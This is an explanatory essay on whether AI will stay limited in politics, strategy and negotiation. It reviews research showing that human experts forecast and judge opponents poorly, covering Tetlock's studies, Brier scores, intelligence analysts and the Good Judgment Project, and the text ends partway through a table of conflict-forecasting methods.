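# Do human experts also fail where feedback is poor and opponents adapt, and does that weaken the proposed limit on AI?

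## What is the proposed limit on AI, and how does human failure bear on it?

Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that even if it outperforms people at programming and mathematics, it will stay limited in politics, strategy and negotiation. Their main reasons are that results in these fields are hard to check, which leaves a system little to learn from, and that the other people involved adapt to whatever it does. One reply is that human experts face the same problems and also do badly.

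The dispute matters more now that AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own, finish long technical tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. The company's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Sceptics can accept such figures and point to open-ended work instead. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, asked models to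 design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Verifiable, unverifiable and adversarial tasks

A verifiable task is one whose result a person or program can check quickly, cheaply and with little dispute, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. A task is unverifiable if its result comes late, is ambiguous, or can't be compared with what another choice would have brought. The difference matters because of reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Newsroom America credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The method is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a new research direction, where nobody can tell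 for months or years whether the choice was good.

An adversarial environment is one in which agents with opposed interests observe what one does and adapt to it. This is separate from whether results can be verified. A mathematical proof is verifiable and has no adversary, since a program can check each step. Poker is adversarial because the other players hide their cards and adjust to one's habits, but the result of each hand is known within minutes. Luck decides single hands, so a player needs thousands of them to learn whether a style of play works, but thousands are easy to play. A forecast of a country's population twenty years from now has no adversary, but the forecaster may have retired by the time the result is known. A peace negotiation is both adversarial and hard to verify. The other side watches and adapts, and afterwards nobody can rerun the talks to learn whether a harder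 line would have brought better terms or another year of war.

A task's difficulty is separate from whether it has poor feedback or an opponent who adapts. Haggling over a salary is easy, for example, but it involves an opponent, while the hard task of proving theorems does not.

The idea that machines do best where success is easy to measure predates language models. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) quotes a 2013 economics paper by Frey and Osborne, who expected computers to excel where the criteria for success "are quantifiable and can readily be evaluated". They reasoned that a programmer had to write a rule for every contingency. That is no longer true, because deep learning networks learn procedures from examples. Erdil grants that checkable success still helps, but now because it makes reinforcement learning easier. The prediction still partly holds although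 its original rationale does not, which is some reason to ask whether any proposed limit comes from the task or from how people currently build AI.

### Three arguments for a limit

Ankit Maloo (2026) argues in *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models* that the limit comes from training. In his opening example, a new employee needs an overloaded designer to review some mockups and asks ChatGPT to draft the message. The draft is courteous and adds that there is no rush. A friend from outside the firm, judging it as a piece of text, thinks it is perfect. A colleague who has been there three years predicts how the designer will respond and advises against sending it, because the designer sorts requests by urgency and will leave this one until last.

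Maloo argues that language models get the same kind of education as the friend. They learn from written text, and then from human raters who approve or reject answers in isolation. Neither kind of training penalizes a concession that reveals a weak position, whereas opponents penalize litigators and negotiators for such concessions year after year. Much of what such experts know is also never written down. An investor's published thesis, for example, leaves out the size of the bet, how it was timed to avoid notice, and what the investor would do if it went wrong.

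Maloo contrasts chess with poker. In chess, both players see the whole board, and a program can compute a best move whoever the opponent is. Poker depends on hidden cards and on what each player infers from the other's bets. Pluribus, a poker program from Meta, calculated how it would act with every hand it might hold and balanced its bets across all of them, so that opponents could infer little from its play. Maloo argues that a language model instructed to bargain aggressively does so in the same way every time. A human counterpart can open with an extreme demand, bluff or leave a term vague, watch how the model responds, and then exploit the pattern.

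This weakness is called exploitability, which is how much an agent loses to an opponent who has learned its weaknesses, rather than how it does on average. Suppose someone playing rock, paper, scissors shows rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. This player breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, so those results don't reveal the weakness. Against an opponent who has noticed the habit and always shows paper, the player loses half the rounds, wins a quarter and ties the rest, for a net loss of one stake every four rounds.

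Maloo thinks more intelligence alone would not solve the problem, because the model would first have to recognise that a polite exchange is a contest. His proposed remedy is to train models among other self-interested agents that probe and adapt, and to grade them on what they obtain. He calls the handicap "permanent" at one point, but this remedy implies that the limit lasts only as long as the current training method does. He argues from illustrations and measures nothing, so the essay does not establish how much models lose to people who probe them.

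In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman attribute the limit on AI to the world it acts in. They argue against the fear that an AI with long-term goals would outmanoeuvre humanity. They grant that such a system may one day exist and would process information far better than any person, but they doubt that this would help much with plans that run for years and involve large numbers of people.

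The argument rests on how prediction error grows as forecasts look further ahead. At short range, a sophisticated method is much more accurate than a crude one. As the horizon lengthens, both get worse, until the sophisticated method does no better than a simple rule of thumb, which takes only modest ability to apply. The main example is weather, where heavy computation improves forecasts for days to weeks ahead but not beyond that. The argument also draws on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice that forecasters skip both the questions that any simple rule can answer and the "cloud-like" ones on which no amount of effort helps. If long-range strategy depends on long-range prediction, extra cognitive skill must bring diminishing returns there too. Much the same is said to hold for manipulating people, on the grounds that being smarter than a dog doesn't help much in getting its bone away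 from it.

Barak and Edelman also cite data from Swedish army entrance examinations. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, mayors about 0.6, and doctors 1.2. They argue that if raw information processing were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, around three standard deviations above the mean. This inference is shaky because boards and voters pick leaders for many reasons, and because the scores show how able current leaders are but not how much better a far abler person would do. Barak and Edelman anticipate part of this objection and reply that firms paying so much for executives would surely have hired cleverer ones if cleverness made them better at the job.

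Their essay also makes an argument about learning. If a system receives its reward only after a long chain of actions, and each action carries some chance of a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain. With a 5% risk at each step, about 36% of attempts get through 20 steps and about 0.6% get through 100. A chess program can get round this by replaying a position as often as it likes, but a government cannot go back in time to try a different policy.

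Barak and Edelman also make an unusual comparison, between two hypothetical firms: one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. A strategic AI must therefore beat a person with good AI tools, and they expect its advantage to be small, if it has any.

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute on AI as "normal technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there are few real-world mental tasks where human limitations are so severe that AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess. Chess rewards fast calculation, unlike most of life. In many other areas, they expect a high irreducible error, meaning the error that even the best possible forecaster would make with the information obtainable, and they believe people are already close to that level.

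Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people in two such areas: forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. In forecasting, AI would have to beat trained forecasters, especially teams of them, perhaps using simple automated tools. The obvious candidates are superforecasters, people selected for their record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. They complain that existing tests of persuasion require too little of the subjects. In one, subjects only said whether they believed a claim, and in another, giving in cost them a £20 bonus that went to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their own predictions are somewhat vague, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration or limited patience.

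### Shortfall and ceiling

These arguments do not all support the same conclusion. Maloo's supports a shortfall claim, that AI will stay below skilled humans at unverifiable and adversarial tasks. This claim requires humans to have something valuable that AI lacks, which for Maloo is the experience of having opponents punish one's mistakes. Barak and Edelman, like Narayanan and Kapoor, argue mainly for a ceiling claim, that humans are already near the best possible performance at such tasks, so AI cannot do much better. The ceiling claim could hold even if humans had no special ability. For example, people could be very bad at predicting wars and still be near the ceiling if wars are nearly unpredictable.

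The word "mainly" allows for some overlap. The argument about rewards at the end of long chains is a reason AI might learn strategy badly, so it belongs with the shortfall claim. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise point out that a program learned chess in hours by playing itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades because every trial on a real road carried a risk. They add that learning about policy or organisations would require experiments on people, which societies will not allow to be done quickly.

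It would also take different evidence to refute each claim. Parity means performing about as well as skilled humans, and superiority means reliably beating them, including when they adapt. The shortfall claim is that AI will not reach parity, while the ceiling claim is that AI may reach parity but will not be greatly superior. An AI that matched the best human forecasters would therefore refute the shortfall claim for forecasting but fit the ceiling claim.

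Erdil argues that AI will not permanently fall short of humans on any mental task. He reasons that if a human brain can perform a task, resources like the brain's own should be enough to build a neural network that performs it: about 10^15 operations a second to run the network, about 10^24 operations to train it, the data that a person meets in a lifetime, and a learning algorithm of less than 100 megabytes, since its blueprint fits in the genome. In March 2025, he judged that for most tasks developers had everything except the algorithm. The argument sets no date, and it does not refute the ceiling claim, because the brain is evidence only that human-level performance is possible. It also relies on tasks that humans can do, while the reply from human failure relies on tasks where they fail.

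### The reply from human failure

Maloo comes near the reply in a footnote, where he concedes that people are exploitable too and answers that they learn from it over a career. Written out as an argument, the reply goes like this:

1. In politics, strategy and negotiation, feedback is poor and opponents adapt.
2. Human experts learn and work under these same conditions.
3. Human experts perform poorly in these fields, often little better than simple rules or people without their training.
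4. If the same conditions hold back humans and AI alike, they give no reason to expect AI to stay below humans.
5. To have large effects in these fields, including harmful ones, an AI needs only to perform about as well as the people who now act in them.

Poor feedback and adaptive opponents do not show that AI will remain less capable than skilled humans in these fields, or that it will be unable to do great harm there.

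The reply is an objection to the shortfall claim. A poor human record could count for or against the ceiling claim. Experts may fail because they reason badly, which leaves room for better forecasts, or because the events are close to random, which leaves almost none. Distinguishing these causes requires a scoring method that separates errors in reasoning from errors due to randomness.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

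Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the occasions on which a well-calibrated forecaster says 80%, the event follows on about 80% of them. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. The Brier score reflects both in a single number, the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

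Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose three people forecast ten elections, and the incumbent wins five. Anna gives the incumbent a 50% chance every time. Ben gives five of the incumbents an 80% chance, and four of them win. He gives the other five a 20% chance, and one of them wins. Carla says 100% wherever Ben says 80%, and 0% wherever he says 20%.

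| Forecaster | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Perfect | None | 0.25 |
| Ben | Perfect | Good | 0.16 |
| Carla | Poor (overconfident) | As good as Ben's | 0.20 |

Ben's score is 0.16, the average of the squares of eight gaps of 0.2 and two of 0.8. Each of Carla's eight hits adds nothing to her total, and each of her two misses adds a full point. If she had missed a third race, she would have scored 0.30, worse than Anna, who knows nothing about any of the races.

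We can also use the example to calculate irreducible error. Suppose that everything one could find out before these elections, including polls and history, only lets a forecaster sort the incumbents into strong ones, who win 80% of the time, and weak ones, who win 20%. Then no forecaster, human or machine, can expect to score better than 0.16 in the long run. Ben has reached that limit, even with two wrong calls out of ten. Carla's score is 0.04 worse, and a machine could remove that excess error by making her probabilities less extreme, without knowing anything about politics that she does not. Narayanan and Kapoor's allowance for poor calibration therefore matters to their prediction, because if most experts resemble Carla, an AI could beat them by a clear margin without discovering anything new about the world.

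## How well do experts predict politics?

Much of the evidence that experts predict politics poorly goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In 1984 he sat on a National Research Council committee on American-Soviet relations and heard renowned specialists make authoritative predictions that contradicted each other. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (Epstein, 2019), the specialists were not swayed by counterarguments, and Tetlock decided to collect forecasts and see which came true. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock rejects the common claim that the book proved experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Later research on other experts has found both worse and much better results.

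### Tetlock's 284 experts

The 284 forecasters came from fields such as political science, economics and journalism, and averaged more than 12 years of experience in their specialties. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that each question offered three outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. For example, an expert might forecast whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or strengthen it at the next election, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or somewhere between. Most forecasts looked one to five years ahead, and the project ran for almost 20 years because Tetlock had to wait for the outcomes.

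Accounts of the study disagree about its size, apparently because of this format. *Why experts get future wrong* (2011), a review of a popular book on failed predictions, gives 27,451 forecasts. Epstein gives 82,361 and calls them probability estimates. Three probabilities for each of 27,451 questions would make 82,353, so the smaller figure most likely counts answered questions and the larger one counts every probability, though this leaves eight estimates unexplained. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, mention about 29,000 predictions, which is close to the smaller figure.

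Of the rivals Tetlock compared with the experts, psychology undergraduates at Berkeley did worst. They would have done better by giving each outcome a one-in-three chance, and the experts did only slightly better than that method. On Collins's reading, simple rules that assumed the recent past would continue beat the experts. Statistical models that predicted a variable from past data beat them by a wide margin. Tetlock has since described the comparison with simple rules more mildly. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write that experts "had trouble beating" base rates, meaning the past frequency of each outcome, when they forecast changes of leader, policy and economic indicators.

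The experts were also overconfident. According to a review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they considered certain did not.

Neither years of experience nor working in one's own specialty made forecasts noticeably better. The non-specialists, whom Tetlock called "dilettantes", held doctorates and were forecasting outside their precise area (Gavin, Yagudin and Arb, 2022, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*), so this does not show that amateurs did as well as specialists. A scholar of Soviet politics, for example, did about as well on Canada as a scholar of Canada. The finding suggests that narrow specialisation added little, while the undergraduates' scores suggest that general political knowledge, or at least general education, added a good deal.

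The experts' accuracy depended more on how they thought than on their credentials. Borrowing from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who explain everything through one big idea, from foxes, who combine many smaller ones and distrust grand theories. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. They also learned more from unexpected results. Tetlock calculated how much each expert should have changed their mind after such a result, given the probabilities they had stated earlier. Foxes made 59% of that change and hedgehogs made 19%.

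Foxes overestimated probabilities more than experts overall when Tetlock split a question, such as whether Quebec would leave Canada, into many separate scenarios. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the total averaged 1.58 for all experts and 2.09 for foxes. Foxes could imagine how almost any scenario might happen, and they gave each one some probability.

Tetlock did not design his study to draw out experts' best forecasts. To persuade wary professionals to take part, he promised them anonymity, so they had nothing to gain or lose from their accuracy. Collins suspects that many answered off the top of their heads, though he adds that people with models of their own field should still have done better within it. Tetlock therefore measured what experts say when asked, which is also how many of them reach the public.

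### Were the questions too hard?

The economist Bryan Caplan admired the book but thought it underrated experts. On Econlib (2007), he argued that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". Tetlock had deliberately left out what he called dumb questions, which experts would nearly always have got right and a chimp guessing at random would not. He had also sorted the possible answers into three sensible ranges, so the chimp could not pick an absurd growth rate such as a million per cent.

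A forecaster can know quite a lot and still do "barely better than a chimp" on some questions. Suppose a question has three possible outcomes, one of which happens half the time and the others a quarter of the time each. If the error is the sum of the squared gaps between forecast and result for all three outcomes, giving each outcome an equal chance scores 0.667. A forecaster who knows the true frequencies exactly, but nothing about the particular case, scores 0.625 on average, which is only 6% lower.

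Caplan's objection does less to explain why experts lost to simple rules and statistical models. The rules and models were tested on the same questions, with the same three possible answers, so the difficulty of the questions can't account for the gap. Collins makes this point, and argues that extrapolation is the fairer baseline anyway, since anyone can get a forecast from a simple rule for almost nothing. Caplan also had no data on the easy questions that Tetlock left out. When Caplan responded to the book in 2005, the economist Robin Hanson called the idea "a fine hypothesis" in a comment on Econlib and hoped that someone would test it.

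Caplan also complained that readers took Tetlock's book as a vindication of ordinary people's judgment, although its one major comparison with laypeople showed the opposite. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock likewise calls it a "somewhat dangerous misreading" to use the book as a reason for ignoring experts on the consequences of Brexit.

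### Security officials who would have done better by saying 50%

Tetlock's experts mostly studied or commented on politics, whereas the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested people who work in it. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) draws on 63,130 judgments from 1,894 national security officials at four colleges for senior officers and civilians in Canada, Europe and the United States. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and 73% were serving in the military. Each estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true. In most year groups over 90% took part, so the participants were not a self-selected few.

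When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of the officials Friedman scored did worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. Friedman calculates that 96% would have improved their score by being less certain of every answer.

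Like the overconfident Carla in the earlier example, the officials knew something, since the statements they rated as likelier were true more often. But a statement given 90% that is true 57% of the time scores about 0.354 on average. Had the officials said 57% instead, they would have had a better score of 0.245. Overconfidence did nearly all of the damage to their score, but they also knew little, since 0.245 is hardly better than the score for always saying 50%.

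Friedman also found that respondents were biased towards believing whatever claim they were asked to assess. For example, he asked half of a group how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to about 100%, but over 280 such questions they added up to 110%.

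Friedman gave randomly chosen officials a short text explaining that earlier groups had been overconfident. They spent about two minutes reading it, and their average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for officials who did not see it. That is a notable improvement for so little reading, but the average was still above 0.250.

These were quick survey answers, and Friedman presents them as evidence about intuition. About 96% of the judgments concerned present facts that an official at work could look up, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Only 2,546 were forecasts. Officials were even more overconfident on those, although they may have been harder. The survey is therefore better evidence of how much officials trust their first impressions than of how well governments predict.

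### Intelligence analysts who were too cautious

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts that a government used. The forecasts came from internal reports that 15 Canadian analysts of the Middle East and Africa wrote between 2005 and 2011. The analysts attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts. For example, one forecast, with identifying details removed, said it was very unlikely (one chance in ten) that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months. Two specialists from outside the analysts' division then judged what had happened.

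The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. Giving every forecast the same probability, equal to the share of predicted events that happened, would have scored 0.240. Mandel and Barnes calculated that the forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, against about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's book. The analysts were well calibrated. Where they erred, they were underconfident, so events they called likely happened even more often than they said. They rarely gave probabilities near 50%, so their good calibration did not come from hedging.

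The study could overstate the analysts' accuracy in several ways. Mandel and Barnes left about 20% of the numerical forecasts out of the main analysis because they were too vague to score as clearly right or wrong. They also left out forecasts that used words like "could" or "might" instead of numbers. When they recalculated the score with each group put back in, on cautious assumptions, they got 0.090 and 0.097, which are still very good. But they report no score for a rule such as "nothing much will change", which is much harder to beat than the average frequency of all the events together. Such a rule might also have done well if many of the forecasts said that a war would not start or an alliance would not form.

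*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same researchers, examined whether easy topics explained the earlier results. It covers 3,622 forecasts, this time expressed in words such as "likely", of which the researchers could score 2,013. The study again found very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence, and it found no support for the easy-topics explanation. For instance, accuracy was just as good among the key judgments that reports highlight for policymakers, which is reassuring, although important questions are not always hard.

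### How both findings can be true

Friedman's officials scored 0.280 and the Canadian analysts 0.074, but the two groups did such different tasks that the scores do not conflict. The most obvious difference is that Friedman chose the questions for his officials, while the analysts chose their own. Friedman's statements covered military, economic and political affairs all over the world, and each official had to answer whatever came up. The analysts wrote about a region they had studied, sometimes for years, and could leave out a question, such as whether a minister would resign, if they had no idea of the answer.

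The analysts also had time and help. An official answered dozens of questions in one sitting, whereas a forecast in a Canadian report started with one analyst, who consulted colleagues and other officials before a manager reviewed it. Mandel and Barnes describe it as the product of an organisation more than of a person. They suspect that having to defend forecasts to sceptical superiors made analysts cautious. That would fit their finding that analysts were most underconfident on difficult and important subjects. In most research on judgment, harder questions make people more overconfident.

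The forecasters differed as well. Most of Friedman's officials were military officers with a wide range of jobs, while the Canadians were full-time regional analysts, usually with postgraduate degrees. Experience helped somewhat among the Canadians, unlike in Tetlock's study. Senior analysts, who wrote 68% of the forecasts, were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

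Neither study shows how much each difference contributed. Finding out would require giving the same questions to officials answering alone and to a unit that researches and reviews its answers. Other evidence from intelligence agencies is mixed. Friedman cites a study by Nicholas Miller of 199 American judgments about nuclear proliferation, which were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. He also cites a study of 99 US forecasts on various subjects, which were poorly calibrated overall. The good Canadian record therefore may not hold for intelligence services in general. Agencies also seldom know how accurate their estimates are. Friedman and Zeckhauser note in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the US intelligence community does not systematically score its estimates.

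### The Good Judgment Project

If unaided experts do badly and reviewed reports do well, better methods might improve forecasts in general. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, started a tournament to test this. Five research teams competed to forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers.

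The project recruited its forecasters, volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, through professional societies, alumni groups and blogs. In the first year, it randomly assigned 2,246 of them to different conditions. Some worked alone, others worked in online teams, and some took a training course of about 45 minutes. The course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. At the end of the year, the project put the most accurate 2%, 60 people now called superforecasters, into five elite teams.

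Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report how each group did in the second year. They used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so the figures below are half of theirs, which puts yes-or-no questions on the same scale as the other scores here. (A few questions had more than two possible answers.)

| Group in the second year | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
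|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, with training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In a team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In a team, with training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Everyone's forecasts improved as the deadline approached and more news came in. In a question's first week, untrained people working alone were only a little more accurate than if they had always forecast 50%, while superforecasters were already about as accurate as those people were in the last week. The project assigned people to training and teams at random, so it could show that both improved accuracy.

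The superforecasters' lead is harder to explain. They were more able to begin with, but they also had excellent teammates and a flattering title, and the project did not test these factors separately. Luck cannot explain much of the lead. If accuracy were luck, about 2% of superforecasters would have stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next, but Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that roughly 70% did.

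Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues credit better recruitment, training, and teamwork or prediction markets with improvements of about 10% each. The largest gain came from better statistical methods of combining the finished forecasts, which added another 35% over a plain average. The main method was to move the average further from 50%. Suppose that two people start from even odds and each arrives at 70% after learning something that the other does not know. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds, 7 to 3 times 7 to 3, and arrive at about 84%. A plain average doesn't account for independent pieces of evidence pointing the same way, and moving it further from 50% partly corrects for this. The correction should be larger when the forecasters' information is more varied.

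The project's best algorithm, which combined these methods, was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts, and its error was 60% lower than a simple average of the control group's forecasts. Most questions closed within a year. Kokotajlo adds that the organisers, like Tetlock in his book, excluded easy questions by picking ones on which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%.

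### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts?

The research consultancy Arb found much less evidence than one would expect for a popular claim about the project, that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. The claim first appeared in a 2013 newspaper column, after someone leaked results from the tournament.

technicalities and colleagues traced it to an unpublished paper by Seth Goldstein and others. Goldstein's team compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market inside the US intelligence community, where analysts with clearances traded on the answers to the same questions. The project's best method did have about 35% less error. But that method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters, weighted them by their past accuracy and other traits, and made the combined forecast more extreme.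 Goldstein's team picked it out afterwards as the best of about twenty methods. When the project's volunteers used a prediction market as the analysts did, the two groups performed about equally well. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts.

So most of the advantage may have come from the algorithm. Combining the analysts' forecasts the same way might have shrunk or closed the gap. The analysts may also have been trading outside their specialties. Christian Ruhl, commenting on the Arb review, gives the example of an expert on the Horn of Africa guessing the price of the rouble. The company that now sells superforecasters' predictions confirmed to Arb that the paper had no group made up only of superforecasters. Arb found no other study that directly compared superforecasters with intelligence analysts.

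Volunteers using public sources predicted roughly as well as professionals with access to secret information, at least when both traded in a market. The secret information seems to have helped less than one might expect, or the market reflected it poorly.

Comparing a prediction market with analysts' usual reports is harder still, because the reports rarely state numbers. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, had five analysts read US intelligence reports and infer the probabilities the writers had in mind. Stastny and Lehner concluded that the intelligence community's internal market was more accurate than the reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, disputed this because the five readers' own forecasting accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of the forecasts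 they read into the reports. The study may therefore have measured the readers' accuracy rather than that of the reports.

### Forecasts for five, ten and twenty-five years

Political strategy often aims at results decades away, and the tournaments provide little evidence about forecasts that long-range. Open Philanthropy points out that old long-range predictions are hard to score because they tend to be vague and because governments may no longer measure what the forecaster had in mind. But Tetlock asked some long-range questions alongside his main study, and by 2022 he could score them.

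Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to forecast events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups judged which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and conduct a nuclear test. The 1997 group also judged which borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. He left out countries like Iceland, where anyone could have predicted that nothing would happen.

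Specialists in nuclear proliferation scored 0.034 on average across the three forecast horizons, and the other forecasters scored 0.057 (lower is better). Giving every country the same, correct average risk would have scored about 0.078. That benchmark was unfairly strong, since nobody could have known the average in advance, but the specialists still beat it comfortably. On borders, the specialists and the others scored about the same (0.097 and 0.092), and both groups again beat the average rate. As the horizon lengthened, errors on borders grew about two and a half times as fast as errors on proliferation.

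*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a later reply by the same researchers, presents these results as evidence against the common beliefs that specialists in world politics can hardly beat well-informed generalists and that accuracy always falls steeply with time. These are broad conclusions to draw from so little data. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were proliferation specialists. All the nuclear changes came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. The scale had steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues list most of these faults themselves and call it surprising that they found anything worth reporting.

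They also checked how much the result depended on how history turned out. The proliferation specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, but would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The study suggests that some things are foreseeable 25 years ahead, which counts against the view that long-range political forecasting is hopeless. It can't show how many, and it deliberately left out fast-moving events like elections.

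### What "experts fail" can fairly mean

Tetlock told Wharton Magazine that a researcher can make forecasters look bad by asking intractable questions or good by asking easy ones. The Good Judgment Project took its questions from the intelligence community partly for that reason. Anyone who claims that experts fail therefore has to specify which questions the experts were asked and what baseline they were compared with.

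Experts do not clearly fail when compared with ordinary people. Tetlock's experts easily beat the undergraduates. The best evidence that experts do fail this comparison is that Friedman's officials were about as overconfident as online workers who answered one version of his survey, but that concerns confidence more than knowledge. The third step of the reply from human failure is that experts often do little better than simple rules or people without their training. The comparison with simple rules has good support, but the one with untrained people needs qualifying, since the Good Judgment volunteers who did so well had practice, regular scores and, in many cases, training in forecasting.

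Statistical models predicted far better than Tetlock's experts, but a model needs a series of past cases to learn from. Economic growth and changes of government have such a series, but the question of whether a particular ceasefire will survive a particular general's death does not. For questions like that, the choice is often between an expert's judgment and a crude guess from loosely similar cases. Predicting what one opponent will do next is a problem of this kind.

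How well AI must predict to match human experts also depends on which experts it is compared with. A program that always answered 50% would beat most security officials who answer alone and quickly. Matching a reviewed intelligence report or a team of superforecasters is much harder. A system described as "as good as a human expert" could therefore add nothing to a government's judgment or rival its best analysis.

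## How well do experts judge opponents and choose strategy?

Tetlock's experts mostly forecast conditions and events, such as economic growth or the result of an election. A negotiator or a general has to predict what particular people on the other side will decide. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong (2007), in *The Ombudsman*, asked experts and undergraduates to predict such decisions in eight real conflicts. Experts were right 32% of the time and undergraduates 29%, while choosing at random would have been right 28% of the time.

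### Predicting decisions in eight conflicts

In one of the conflicts, in 1975, Syria dammed the Euphrates and reduced the flow of water to Iraq as it began to fill the reservoir. Troops gathered on the border, and Saudi Arabia called the two governments together. Participants read an account with the names changed and chose between three outcomes: Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would release more water. In the real conflict, Syria released more water. The other conflicts included a nurses' strike, a pay dispute between American football players and team owners, and a hostile bid for a telephone company.

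Green and Armstrong recruited experts by emailing them conflicts in their field, according to *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004), an earlier version of the study. Industrial relations specialists, for example, received employment disputes, while specialists in conflict management received all eight conflicts. The experts made 106 forecasts. More experience did not improve their accuracy. Experts with less than five years of experience were right in 36% of their forecasts, and those with more were right in 29%. Experts were also right less often when they felt sure of a forecast (28%) than when they felt less sure (41%), according to *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007), a summary by the study's publisher, INFORMS.

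People at Green and Armstrong's talks expected experts to be right about 45% of the time. The experts' actual accuracy varied widely between conflicts. They were right 73% of the time about the nurses, but all eight of their forecasts about the telephone company were wrong.

### Why students acting out a conflict did better

Green also tested several methods that might improve on plain judgment. The most obvious was to ask game theorists, who use mathematics to study how people should choose when the result depends on what others choose. He recruited 21 for *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002), and added two more, along with more conflicts, in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005).

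Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to list similar past conflicts, rate how similar each one was, and say what outcome it suggested. An administrator then turned these answers into a forecast. Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, tested the common advice to imagine yourself in the other person's position. In a third method, groups of students role-played the people in each conflict, and Green used their decisions as the forecast.

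| Method | Forecasters | Forecasts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | None | 28% |
| Judgment alone | Students | 29% |
| Judgment alone | Experts | 32% |
| Knowledge of game theory | Game theorists | 31% |
| Imagining oneself in each role | Students | 33% |
| Imagining oneself in each role | Naval postgraduates | 31% |
| Structured analogies | Experts | 46% |
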